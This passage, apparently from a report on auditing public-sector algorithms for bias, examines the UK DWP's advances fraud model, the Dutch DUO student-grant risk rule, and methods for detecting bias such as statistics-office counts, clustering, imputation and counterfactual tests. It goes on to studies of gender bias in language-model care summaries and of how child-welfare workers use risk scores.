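Infra-marginality distorts the outcome test, just as it distorts error rates. Suppose an office investigates everyone whose risk of fraud is above 50%. In group A, half the people it flags have a risk of 60% and half have a risk of 90%. In group B, everyone it flags has a risk of 60%. The hit rates are 75% for group A and 60% for group B, so an auditor using the outcome test would wrongly conclude that the office is too strict with group B. The office applies the same threshold to both groups, and the hit rates differ because group A has more people far above it.

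Hit rates can also be equal when two groups are held to different standards. Suppose the office flags anyone in group C whose risk is above 30%. Half of the people it flags have a 40% risk and half have an 80% risk, so the hit rate is 60%, the same as in group B. But someone with a 40% risk faces an investigation in group C and not in group B. So the 0.97 for non-UK nationals doesn't prove that they are held to the same standard as UK nationals.

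A better test compares people close to the threshold. In the first example, the least risky people flagged in groups A and B both have a risk of 60%, so the apparent bias disappears. DWP could run this test, because it has a score for every request and caseworkers don't see the scores. But the model flags few requests, and fewer still are near the threshold, so DWP might have to combine several years of data.

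### What random control cases add

DWP also sends caseworkers a random sample of requests that the model rated as low risk. Without these cases, DWP would have outcomes only for the requests that the model or another check had flagged, a problem called selective labels. These control cases show how much fraud the model misses.

They could also show whether a high referral rate is justified. In this invented example, each group makes 10,000 requests and 20% of referrals are correct. The two right-hand columns have the same referrals but different amounts of missed fraud:

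| | UK nationals | Non-UK nationals, little missed fraud | Non-UK nationals, more missed fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests referred | 200 | 454 | 454 |
| Fraud found among them | 40 | 91 | 91 |
| Fraud rate among other requests | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| Total fraudulent requests | 236 | 282 | 568 |
| Share of fraud that the model catches | 17% | 32% | 16% |

If the model misses little fraud by non-UK nationals, their requests contain only about a fifth more fraud than those of UK nationals but get more than twice as many referrals. If it misses more of their fraud, the referrals are roughly in line with the fraud. DWP's published ratios fit both cases equally well. Control cases broken down by nationality could show which is true, but the assessment uses the control group only to judge the model as a whole.

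On that overall comparison, DWP says the model is 2.9 times more effective than random selection at finding fraudulent requests. The figure depends on how DWP weighted the control sample. According to the assessment, the sample combines high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". If that means half of each, the sample's hit rate is the average of the high-risk rate (H) and the low-risk rate (L), and the model's advantage is

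H / [(H + L)/2] = 2H / (H + L)

This can't exceed 2, even if the low-risk requests contain no fraud at all. To get 2.9, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) must have given the low-risk requests more weight or sampled the same fraction of each group, which would also make low-risk requests the large majority. DWP didn't explain which it did. Its entry for the model in the government's register of algorithms, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, repeats the claim without giving the weights.

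If the control sample does represent all requests, the model still catches less than 12% of the fraud. That share is the proportion of requests it flags, which is under 4%, multiplied by its advantage over random selection.

The 2.9 figure implies that checks on unflagged requests would find fraud about a third as often as checks on flagged ones. The hit rate for couples is 24% of the rate for single claimants. Unless couples make up about a third or more of all referrals, a flagged request from a couple was therefore less likely to be fraudulent than the average unflagged request. A model with accurate scores and a single threshold couldn't produce that result, so infra-marginality probably doesn't explain the low hit rate for couples.

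The overall hit rate also has a rough upper limit of about 22%. DWP estimates that fraud and error on advances came to between £0 and £60 million in 2024-25, which is at most 7.5% of their value, and multiplying that percentage by 2.9 gives the limit. Couples therefore probably don't face many more wrongful referrals than single claimants, even though the model estimates their risk poorly.

That estimate of fraud is weak. DWP's most senior official told MPs that the department has no formal programme of random checks to measure fraud in advances, and infers the level from its wider fraud statistics (Schofield, 2025, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*). But the control group already contains randomly chosen requests, so with the right weights and enough cases it could provide a direct estimate.

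### A refusal is not proof of fraud

All these hit rates depend on caseworkers' decisions. A caseworker might refuse an honest request because the claimant couldn't find a document or the evidence looked unfamiliar. If caseworkers make this mistake more often with one group, they raise its apparent hit rate and make the model look fairer to that group than it is.

For example, suppose the model refers 100 requests from UK nationals, 20 of them fraudulent, and 100 from non-UK nationals, 12 of them fraudulent. Caseworkers refuse all the fraudulent requests, but also 8 honest ones from non-UK nationals. Both groups then have a recorded hit rate of 20%, so the over-referral of non-UK nationals doesn't appear in the data.

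Hiding the model's scores from caseworkers should stop them from refusing a request just because the model flagged it, but it doesn't stop them from treating groups differently for reasons of their own. A second caseworker could recheck a sample of the refusals without seeing the original decision. DWP could also check how many people who were refused an advance later qualified for Universal Credit, because a refusal doesn't automatically end the claim. If many people in one group did, that would be a reason to suspect wrongful refusals.

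DWP also notes that fraudsters lie about their circumstances. Someone using a stolen identity may appear in the data as a young single person or a foreign national without being either. A high fraud rate among requests that appear to come from a group is therefore not evidence that its members are less honest. But honest members still face the extra checks because their requests resemble the fraudulent ones.

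### Small samples, many comparisons and overlapping groups

An audit can miss a real difference because it has too few cases. Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a difference of a given size. For comparing two rates, p₁ and p₂, the number of cases needed in each group for 80% power is roughly

7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

An auditor needs about 1,140 control cases in each group to tell a fraud rate of 2% from one of 4%, and about 13,800 to tell 2% from 2.5%. Nearly all of those people would be honest, and each would face a check that wasn't based on the model's output. Small differences in fraud rates may therefore not be worth measuring precisely. Even so, a result that isn't significant is not evidence of equality. A reader of the assessment can't tell whether the interval around the 0.97 for non-UK nationals is narrow enough to rule out a notable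 disparity.

Running many tests creates the opposite risk, because each extra test makes a false alarm more likely. The assessment makes 16 comparisons, counting the two for claimants aged 66 and over. If no real differences existed and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%. Luck can't explain the overall pattern here, since 15 of the 16 differences were significant. False alarms become a bigger problem when auditors compare combinations of traits. Six age groups split by nationality, couple status and reported illness make 48 subgroups. If no real differences existed, comparing them all with one reference group would produce two or three false alarms on average. An auditor can require stronger evidence from each test, for instance by dividing the 5% error rate by the number of tests, but this makes real differences harder to detect.

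Groups also overlap, so a gap between nationalities might come from a difference in age. Suppose the model refers 5% of people over 55 and 2% of everyone else, whatever their nationality. If 10% of UK nationals and 40% of non-UK nationals are over 55, it will refer 2.3% of UK nationals and 3.2% of non-UK nationals, a relative likelihood of 1.39. Comparing people in the same age group would show no gap between nationalities, which would trace the overall gap to age, but non-UK nationals would still face more referrals.

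DWP says it couldn't study combinations of protected characteristics because it had enough data on only one. But it had age, nationality, couple status and reported illness for the claims it analysed, and could have combined those. Combining them might explain the result for couples, which most needs explaining.

### Savings and the promised retraining

DWP concluded that there was minimal concern about discrimination and that it was reasonable to keep using the model. It also promised to retrain the model and then measure whether the disparities in age and nationality had shrunk. The promise doesn't cover couples, because they had passed DWP's test. The choice of test will matter for other models too. In 2025 the National Audit Office counted four more in development, including one to find claimants who live with a partner but haven't declared it.

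Retraining might not help if the labels are biased. If caseworkers have wrongly refused more requests from one group, a retrained model could learn to flag that group more often.

The case for keeping the model also depends on what it achieves. The model saved £4.4 million over three years, but the National Audit Office found that DWP had no estimate of what it cost. If the hit rate was never above 22%, the model referred at least about 25,000 legitimate requests along with the 7,000 or so that were refused, so it saved at most about £180 for each legitimate request referred. A one-day delay and a search for documents may well do less harm than that, but the £180 is before running costs are deducted.

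DWP also says the model contributed to more than halving the scale of advances fraud. In 2020 auditors estimated this fraud at £100 million to £150 million over 18 months. The estimate for 2021-22, the year before the model's launch in May 2022, was already lower, at £20 million to £85 million, despite using a wider definition of fraud. The 2024-25 estimate of £0 to £60 million overlaps with that range, so it isn't clear how much fraud fell after the launch. The model may deter some fraudsters, which a count of refusals would miss, but DWP introduced other controls over the same period, and the figures don't separate the model's effect from theirs.

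Big Brother Watch wants DWP to stop using any model with unexplained disparities. That would be a sensible response to the result for couples, but a disparity in referrals alone is a weaker reason to stop, since an accurate model would also produce one if fraud rates differed between groups.

In April 2026, Trendall reported that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) would give details of the retraining in an "effectiveness assessment" later that year. DWP wrote to the Public Accounts Committee about that assessment in July (Department for Work and Pensions, 2026), and the committee published the letter in September. No newer fairness assessment seems to be public, although DWP said in 2024 that it would carry one out every quarter.

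The IMA, a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in Britain, has closed its own inquiry. *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) reports that DWP showed IMA staff classified information, and they were satisfied that the model doesn't use nationality as a risk factor. That rules out one cause of the 2.27, but other facts about a claim can stand in for nationality. The IMA also concluded that the EU citizens it protects face no increased risk of disadvantage from the model. This can't be confirmed from DWP's published figures, which don't separate those citizens from other non-UK nationals.

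In October 2026, DWP responded to a request for referral and outcome rates by protected characteristic without giving any rates. It told MPs, in an answer published by UK Parliament, that it uses no AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation.

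## How can bias be found when group data or the system is withheld?

Comparing groups requires a record of who belongs to each, which many public agencies don't have. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts the use of data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, though not on age or sex. The EU's AI Act may let organisations use such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but it is unclear how the two laws fit together, as Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues explain in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025). Even where an agency is allowed to ask, many people leave equality questions blank, and those who answer may differ from those who don't. The missing answers help explain why DWP could test its advances model for so few characteristics.

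Agencies often withhold the systems too, because they fear that fraudsters would learn to evade detection. That fear is sometimes reasonable. If fraudsters knew that a grants agency was suspicious of students who live near their parents, they could register at an address further away. Publishing how often the system flags each ethnic group would help them much less.

### A Dutch rule with three features

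The Dutch government pays students a larger grant if they live away from their parents. From 2012 to 2023 its education agency, DUO, used a simple rule to look for students who claimed this grant while living at home. The rule used their type of education, their age and the distance to their parents' address:

score = education factor × (points for age and distance + adjustment)

The education factor was 1.2 for the lowest levels of vocational education, 1.1 for the higher levels, 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. Students got more points if they were younger or lived closer to their parents. The adjustment added as many as 30 points for some students over 20, depending on their registration history.

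For example, a 21-year-old who lived 3 km from their parents got 65 points. With no adjustment, the score was 78 for a student at the lowest vocational levels and 52 for one at university. DUO treated a score of 60 or more as high risk, so only the vocational student counted as high risk. The score would have been 24 if the vocational student had lived 30 km away.

DUO gave some students higher risk scores without proper justification and never evaluated how the algorithm worked, according to PONT Data&Privacy's *DUO discriminated with risk score fraud approach* (2024). Distance from home may still be a reasonable factor to consider, since someone pretending to have left home might well register with a relative nearby.

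Journalists noticed the pattern without seeing the rule or any official data on ethnicity. They spoke to 32 lawyers who had represented accused students, and 97% of the lawyers' 376 cases involved students from ethnic minorities (DutchNews.nl, 2024). This sample was far from random, because it left out students who paid without hiring a lawyer. The accounting firm PwC then studied the checks for the education ministry using migration statistics for postcodes, but couldn't say with certainty whether DUO had treated similar students alike.

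### Counts from the statistics office

Statistics Netherlands has data on where residents and their parents were born. In 2024 it matched these data to DUO's records and returned only counts for groups of students, such as university students aged 19 or 20. It rounded the counts to the nearest ten and left out groups smaller than ten. The auditors could therefore compare students by origin without learning any individual's background.

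Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), a report by a non-profit foundation, used these counts to follow students through each stage of the process. It compared students with a non-European migration background, meaning that they or a parent were born outside Europe, with students of Dutch origin. These are the results for 2014:

| Stage | Share with a non-European background | Likelihood compared with students of Dutch origin |
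|---|---|---|
| All 248,650 grant recipients | 22.0% | Not applicable |
| High risk under the rule | 36.0% | 2.0 times |
| Selected for a home visit (2,810) | 63.2% | 6.2 times |
| Visited, but no misuse found (1,570) | 45.5% | 3.0 times |

Two of the rule's features, education level and distance from parents, were strong proxies for a non-European background. At the lowest vocational levels, 63% of students had a non-European background, compared with 13% at university. The share was also about four times as high among students living within a kilometre of their parents as among those living more than 50 km away. Age had the opposite effect, because the rule treated younger students as higher risk and students with a non-European background tended to be older, but this didn't cancel out the other two effects.

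The gap grew when staff chose whom to visit. Among students with a high-risk score, those with a non-European background were 5.5 times as likely to get a visit as those of Dutch origin. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced, but suggests that the working instructions may have contributed to the gap, for example by excluding student houses from visits and having staff check whether students had registered with family.

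DUO's visits found misuse by 1,240 students, and 86.3% of these students had a non-European background. The figures imply that DUO found misuse in about 60% of visits to students with that background and 17% of visits to everyone else. An outcome test would therefore show no sign that DUO was too quick to visit students with a non-European background. Algorithm Audit attributes most of the misuse found in this group to excessive checking, but extra visits can't explain why DUO found misuse in a larger share of its visits to these students.

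Students with a non-European background may have misused the grant more often, or officials may have accepted weaker evidence against them. Delta's *Repayment of unjust DUO fines could take years* reports that DUO fined some students after brief conversations with their neighbours. The audit is strong evidence of unequal selection, but it can't show how much of the gap reflected real differences in misuse, because the random sample was too small to show how common misuse was in each group and the auditors couldn't test the visits for bias.

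Combining groups can also hide a disparity. In 2019, students with a non-European background were 0.9 times as likely as those of Dutch origin to get a high-risk score. Many had been born abroad and DUO had no address for their parents, so they scored zero under the rule. The children of non-European migrants were still overrepresented in the high-risk categories, much as in 2014.

### Looking for bias by clustering

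Suppose Statistics Netherlands had not supplied any data. Holstege and colleagues tested whether an auditor could still have found the problem by looking for any kind of student whom the rule flagged unusually often. Their bias measure was 1 for a high-risk student and 0 for anyone else. They left out students whose distance was unknown, set aside 20% of the remaining 214,599 for testing, and ran the following procedure on the rest:

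1. Put all the students in one cluster.
2. Find the cluster in which the bias measure varies most.
3. Split it into two groups of students with similar education, age and distance, ignoring their risk scores.
4. Keep the split if both groups are large enough, and return to step 2 until no more splits are possible.
5. Assign each student in the test data to the cluster whose typical member is most like them.
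6. Test whether the high-risk share in each cluster differs from the share outside it.

For a measure that is either 0 or 1, the standard deviation is √[q(1 − q)], where q is the high-risk share. It is largest when q is one half. If 20% of a cluster of 1,000 students are high risk, the standard deviation is 0.40. Suppose the cluster splits into a group of 600 students, 5% of them high risk, and a group of 400, 42.5% of them high risk. The standard deviations are then 0.22 and 0.49, so the procedure tries to split the second group next.

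The test needs fresh data because a search for groups that differ will find some by chance, even when there are no real differences. In simulations where all clusters had the same true average, they appeared to differ in the data used to find them, but not in the data held back. Holstege and colleagues also use the Bonferroni correction for multiple tests. With three clusters and a 5% error rate, a difference counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.05/3, or about 0.017.

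They found three clusters in the 2014 data:

| | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Cluster 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of students | 56,354 | 123,203 | 35,042 |
| High-risk share | 3% | 19% | 50% |
| Typical members | University students living far from their parents | Students in higher professional education | Vocational students living near their parents |
| Estimated share with a non-European background | 10% | 17% | 41% |

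In the test data, 49% of students in cluster 3 were high risk, compared with 14% of those outside it. The last row uses the official counts, which the clustering did not use. By those counts, the most heavily flagged cluster had about four times the non-European share of the least flagged one. The 2019 data produced two clusters with a similar pattern.

This test is much easier than the ones an auditor would usually face. The clustering used the same three features as the rule, so it was almost bound to find that the rule flagged vocational students who lived near their parents. Several of the researchers also work for Algorithm Audit, which already knew the answer from its earlier study. A harder test would use a model with dozens of features and an auditor who didn't know which groups the model disadvantaged.

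The clusters also depend on the settings. In Algorithm Audit's first attempt, which required at least 25,000 students per cluster, the most heavily flagged cluster contained only students at the higher vocational levels. Yet the rule gave higher scores to students at the lowest levels, who were also more likely to have a non-European background.

A flagged cluster shows only that the system treats people with certain characteristics differently. To establish discrimination, someone still has to work out whether those people belong disproportionately to a protected group and whether the agency can justify the difference. A system may also discriminate without producing an unusual cluster, because clustering could miss a small group or one whose members are spread evenly across the clusters. If officials visited migrants' children more often than other students with the same education, age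 and distance, these clusters would not reveal it.

### The apology and the bill

The government apologised for indirect discrimination in March 2024. Official counts arrived two months later and showed that the problem was worse than earlier inquiries had suggested. Those inquiries had relied on surnames and estimates, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024).

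In November 2024 the government decided to reverse every fine and repayment demand that had resulted from the risk-based checks since 2012. It set aside €61 million for this, including €14 million for administration. Repayments began in September 2025.

The state has since also accepted liability for damages. In Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap's *Studiefinanciering* (2026), a letter to parliament, the education minister promised €500 to each of about 12,000 people who were visited but not penalized. About 10,000 people who were penalized can take €2,000 plus interest or ask for an individual assessment. The minister expects this to cost another €80 million, about half of it for administration, and to take until 2030. Some of the money will go to people who really were living with their parents, because DUO obtained its evidence against them unlawfully too.

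The €500 is a rare official figure for c, the cost in the threshold rule of investigating someone without finding any wrongdoing. But it is a settlement offer for an unlawful home visit and doesn't measure the harm.

A state commission on racism has advised the government to stop profiling people in this way and instead check them at random or check everyone, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission*. A large enough random sample would also show how common misuse is in each group, which the DUO audit couldn't establish.

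### Estimating race from names and addresses

An auditor who has names and addresses can estimate each person's race instead. Elzayn and colleagues did this for American taxpayers. The usual method applies Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in the light of new evidence. For two groups, A and B:

P(A | surname, area) = P(A | surname) × P(area | A) / [P(A | surname) × P(area | A) + P(B | surname) × P(area | B)]

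Suppose 30% of people with a certain surname belong to group A. Of all the people in group A, 0.4% live in a particular area, compared with 0.1% of group B. The probability that someone with this surname in this area belongs to group A is

0.3 × 0.004 / (0.3 × 0.004 + 0.7 × 0.001) = 0.63

The calculation assumes that within each group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live. This assumption can fail if, for example, families from the same country share surnames and settle in the same streets.

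Even if every probability is correct, the estimated gap may not be. Imagine two neighbourhoods of 1,000 people. Group A makes up 80% of the first and 20% of the second, and the auditor knows nothing else about anyone's race. One way to estimate the gap is to count each person in the first neighbourhood as 0.8 of a member of A and 0.2 of a member of B, and to do the reverse in the second. Another is to draw a straight line through the two neighbourhoods' audit rates and extend it to imaginary neighbourhoods made up entirely of one group. The better method depends on how the agency selects people:

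| | Agency audits 10% of A and 5% of B everywhere | Agency audits 10% of the first neighbourhood and 5% of the second |
|---|---|---|
| Audit rate in the first neighbourhood | 9% | 10% |
| Audit rate in the second neighbourhood | 6% | 5% |
| True gap between A and B | 5 points | 3 points |
| Gap estimated by weighting people | 1.8 points | 3 points |
| Gap estimated with a straight line | 5 points | 8.3 points |

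Weighting understates the gap in the first case because it treats everyone in a neighbourhood as equally likely to face an audit. The straight line overstates it in the second case because it attributes the effect of the neighbourhood to race. If race and neighbourhood both matter and push in the same direction, the true gap lies between the two estimates. Elzayn and colleagues used both approaches, so they report the racial gap in IRS audits as a range.

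The Dutch clusters illustrate the first problem with real data. If students with a non-European background were as likely to be high risk as others in the same cluster, the figures above would imply high-risk shares of about 28% for them and 18% for everyone else, a ratio of about 1.5. The ratio in the official counts is 2.0. The two ratios cover slightly different groups, but an estimate from the clusters alone seems to miss much of the gap.

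Errors in the probabilities can distort the result further. A well-off Black family with a common English surname in a mostly white suburb will get a low probability of being Black. If the agency mainly audits poorer people, the calculation will give too little weight to many of the Black taxpayers who are audited least, so it will overestimate the audit rate for Black taxpayers as a whole.

### Testing a model with invented people

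An auditor who has the model can test it without any real person's data. Rotterdam used a machine learning model to choose which welfare recipients to investigate, and suspended it in 2021. Journalists from Lighthouse Reports and the magazine *WIRED* later obtained the model and ran invented recipients through it. Its 315 inputs included age, sex and command of Dutch. The journalists could change one fact about an invented person, keep the rest the same and see how the score changed. The city told them it had never run code to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately.

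A single pair of profiles can mislead, because the effect of one fact may depend on the others. Having a child might raise a single woman's score but leave a married man's unchanged. Testers therefore need many combinations, ideally ones that are common among real recipients. They also can't tell whether a higher score is accurate, because invented people have no real claims to check.

This method is weakest when the model relies on proxies. DUO's rule contained no data on migration background, so two invented students who differed only in where their parents were born would have received the same score. The rule would have passed the test while flagging one group twice as often as the other. Changing the student's education would have changed the score, but the tester would still have needed to know which groups attend which schools.

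### Asking the agency

Freedom-of-information requests need no technical access, but an agency can refuse them. Currie and Spring (2025), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK*, collected 51 requests about automated fraud detection that people had sent to the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) through a public website since 2018. DWP fully answered seven and partly answered 24. When it refused, it mostly argued that fraudsters could use the information to game its systems.

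Together, the 44 documents that DWP released show that it had developed at least five models to score claims, including pilots for undeclared partners, self-employed earnings, housing and undeclared capital. They also include an analysis that found bias in the advances model. But in four cases DWP released documents only after someone complained to the information regulator, and people who had asked for the same information without complaining did not get them.

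An agency can also run outsiders' tests on its own records and return the totals, as Amsterdam did for journalists. This allows much better tests than a document request does, and Lighthouse Reports thinks it could become a template for auditing public algorithms under privacy law. But outsiders have to trust the agency's figures. A regulator could reduce this risk by rerunning a few of the tests.

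### Language models that summarise care records

Public bodies have begun to use language models to write documents that officials rely on. Bias in these documents is harder to measure because there may be no score or flag to compare. English councils, for instance, use language models to summarise the case notes of people who need social care. If a summary understates someone's needs, a social worker may offer less help without seeing what it left out.

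Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested this with real records of older people from a London council. Rickman made a second version of each record with the person's gender swapped, so "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith", then excluded records that would not make sense after the swap, such as those mentioning a mastectomy, and kept only pairs that matched sentence by sentence in length. This left 617 pairs. Four models summarised both versions at six different lengths, producing 29,616 summaries.

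Rickman then compared their tone, topics and word choice. One of the three programs for scoring tone gave different scores to the male and female versions of the original records, so Rickman dropped it.

Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant differences between men and women. Google's Gemma wrote more negative summaries about men, with more emphasis on their physical and mental health, and more often understated women's needs. Digital Watch's *AI tools risk gender bias in women's health care* gives an example in which a summary described an 84-year-old man as having a "complex medical history" and "poor mobility". When the same notes were about a woman, the summary described her as "independent" despite her limitations. A more negative summary may therefore benefit the patient if it leads to more care.

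The study measured wording, so it can't show whether anyone received less care. Llama 3 also wrote the gender-swapped records, which could have made them easier for Llama 3 to summarise consistently. Both models date from 2024, so the results are little evidence about today's models. They do show that two models released in the same year can behave very differently, so a council should test the one it plans to use.

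Similar tests in 2026 have mostly looked at medicine. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) audits language models that decide how urgently emergency patients need care. It changes a patient's gender and name separately and together, to see which of them affects the answer. It also measures how often a model changes its answer when the patient's details stay the same. If, for example, that happens in 3% of cases and swapping the gender changes 5% of answers, most of the apparent effect could be noise.

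Some tests vary other traits besides gender. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) describes an earlier study that ran 1,000 emergency cases through nine models, with 32 versions of each case. The models' recommendations differed by race, housing status and income in ways that had no medical justification. The 2026 paper examines whether models rate children's cases as too urgent or not urgent enough, because an overall count of changed answers would not show the direction of the error.

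There is less evidence from other services. Subbiah, Mian and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Story Gets Told?*, found race and gender bias in how language models summarised interviews about people's lives. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026) warns that police summaries could also emphasise different things depending on a person's gender, but its evidence comes from care records, so a police force would need to run its own test.

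### What each method can and can't find

| Method | Access it needs | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts from a statistics office | The agency's records and official data on origin | Gaps between real groups at each stage | Very small groups, and whether a gap is justified |
| Clustering | Individual records and flags | Kinds of people whom the system flags unusually often | Their ethnicity, and unequal treatment within a cluster |
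| Imputed race | Names, addresses and flags | The approximate gap between racial groups | The exact gap, and groups that names and addresses don't distinguish |
| Invented profiles | The model, or a way to query it | The direct effect of a fact that the model uses | The combined effect of proxies, and how many real people it affects |
| Altered records | A language model and realistic texts | Changes in wording or advice when a trait changes | The effect on officials' decisions |
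| Tests run by the agency | The agency's cooperation | Any gap that its data can reveal | Errors or dishonesty in the figures it returns |
| Freedom-of-information requests | A legal right to ask | Undisclosed systems and the agency's own tests | Whatever the agency withholds |

Clustering and invented profiles are useful for a first search, but neither can measure a gap between ethnic groups without outside information about ethnicity. If a statistics office already holds that information, its counts are more reliable than imputation and reveal less about individuals. DUO could probably have asked for such counts in any of the eleven years it used the rule.

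## Do officials correct a biased score or pass it on?

Governments often answer a finding of bias by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. This defence works only if that person tends to correct the score's mistakes. In the Dutch student-grant checks, the staff who chose which students to visit instead roughly tripled the disparity in the scores.

An official can pass on a biased score by deferring to it. Psychologists call it automation bias when people trust a machine's output over other evidence. Officials are especially tempted to defer when they are short of time or expect to be blamed for ignoring a high score if something goes wrong.

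An official can also override the score for some people but not others. Suppose a model flags 40 of every 100 claims from each of two groups, and its flags are equally reliable for both. Caseworkers approve 20 of the flagged claims in group A without investigation, but only 10 in group B. They then investigate 20% of all claims from group A and 30% from group B, although the model would pass an audit. The same discretion could cancel out a bias in the score.

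An official may also investigate a case more thoroughly because the model flagged it. Suppose 20% of claims contain an error whether or not the model flags them, so the flags are worthless. A routine check finds half of the errors and a thorough one finds them all. If caseworkers save the thorough checks for flagged claims, they will find errors in 20% of those and 10% of the rest, and the model will seem to double the hit rate. If the model flags one group more often, caseworkers will also record more errors for that group, and the next version of the model will learn from those records.

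### Child protection in Allegheny County

The best-studied case is in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. State law requires the county to investigate reports of child abuse, but its staff decide which reports of neglect to pursue. Since August 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes the original version, which combined two models. They predicted whether, within two years, someone would report the child again if the county didn't investigate, and whether the child would enter foster care if it did. Staff saw a single score from 1 to 20, the highest that either model gave any child in the family.

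A call screener makes a recommendation before running the tool, and a supervisor then sees the score and decides. In the tool's original version, a foster-care score of 18 or more triggered a "mandatory" investigation, but supervisors could cancel it if they recorded their reasons. They cancelled it for 21% of these children.

Cheng and colleagues compared the workers' decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every family that scored 15 or more. They found that the workers reduced the gap between Black and white children from 20 percentage points to 9. The county then sent them a newer dataset and recommended different rules for excluding cases. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, reran everything and got these results:

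| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |

The comparison slightly favors the workers, because they investigated 47% of these children, while following the tool alone would have meant investigating 59%. But the gap would still have been 11.7 points if the county had investigated only the mandatory cases, about 27% of the children. So the workers' smaller gap isn't just a result of investigating fewer children.

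The new data also reversed a finding about accuracy. The tool alone had seemed 4.5 points more accurate than the workers, but now it seemed 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think these data can show which is better. Accuracy is also hard to measure here because an investigation can lead to the foster-care placement that the tool is meant to predict.

Cheng and colleagues watched and interviewed 13 workers to find out why they disagreed with the tool. Workers complained that the score ignored the current allegation and was too high for families who relied on public services. One family with a long history of using them scored 20, but the caseworker wanted to close the report because the child was already in custody. Some workers took into account racial bias among the people who report families, while others said they paid no attention to race.

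Interviews can make decisions sound more thoughtful than they were, but some stronger evidence comes from a technical fault that, for more than a year, made the tool show wrong scores for some families. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) summarises a study of the fault by De-Arteaga and colleagues. The study found that workers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, so they can't have been deferring to it blindly.

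### Did the tool improve on what came before?

Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the tool was never meant to work alone, so a hypothetical comparison with the tool acting alone proves little. They compare decisions before and after its introduction, using 79,725 neglect reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving only white children. The tool reduced that gap by 3.3 points. Among the highest-scoring families, whom the county investigates by default, it reduced the gap by 6 points, or about two-thirds.

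These results can be reconciled with the earlier study. Black families tend to score higher, so following the score rigidly would produce a large overall racial gap in investigations. Workers' judgement offset some of that gap, but workers had also been more likely to investigate Black families than white families with the same score. The default offset some of this second disparity.

A smaller gap would be a poor result if it meant missing more children in danger. Rittenhouse and colleagues looked at cases where staff closed a report without an investigation and a child entered foster care within six months. These cases fell from 1.5% to 1.2% of reports involving white children, and from 3.0% to 2.7% of those involving Black children.

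This is fairly good evidence that the tool helped, but the study wasn't a randomised trial, so something else that changed in 2016 could have contributed. The overall gap fell sharply in the first year and then widened again, although the improvement among high-scoring families lasted. Two of the three authors disclose that they built the tool and still work with the county.

Neither study can show whether the score itself is fair. Officials and courts decide whether to place a child in foster care, and their decisions may reflect their biases as well as the danger to the child. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites research arguing that tools like Allegheny's embed the system's heavy surveillance of some families. Black people make up 13.5% of the county's population, but about half of the reports involve a Black child. A screener can close an unfounded report, but can't act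 on cases involving white families that nobody reported.

### Two experiments in Colorado

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a randomised trial of a similar tool, covering 4,681 children in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers discussed each report. For about half of the families, chosen at random, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal from home. They wrote the score down in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

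Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families overall and no more of the children with high scores. The teams seem to have used the score as a quick summary of the family's history, which left them more attention for recent changes. When they had the score, they also investigated fewer low-scoring Black children, with no detectable increase in harm.

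The hospital records are a major strength, because the social workers didn't create them. But the main measure, an index of six kinds of hospital visit, improved by only 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The researchers had specified the index's components in advance, but not the index itself. The result for Black children comes from roughly 170 children, under 4% of the sample. Grimon and Mills estimate that workers with the tool did better than the tool would have done alone, but the law didn't allow them to test this directly.

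Douglas, another Colorado county, benefited much less from its tool. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of team meetings about 207 reports, some of which came with a score. The scores changed only two decisions, both towards stepping in. Workers accepted scores that matched their view and ignored those in the middle of the range. When a score contradicted their view, they usually explained it away, for example by saying it put too much weight on old history.

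The timing may partly explain the difference. The Douglas teams looked at the score after reaching an initial decision, whereas the teams in the larger trial saw it before deliberating. Asking for a judgement first protects against deference to the score, but it may also make the score nearly useless. The counties differed in other ways too, and the Douglas workers were new to the tool and knew researchers were recording them.

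### Judges with risk scores

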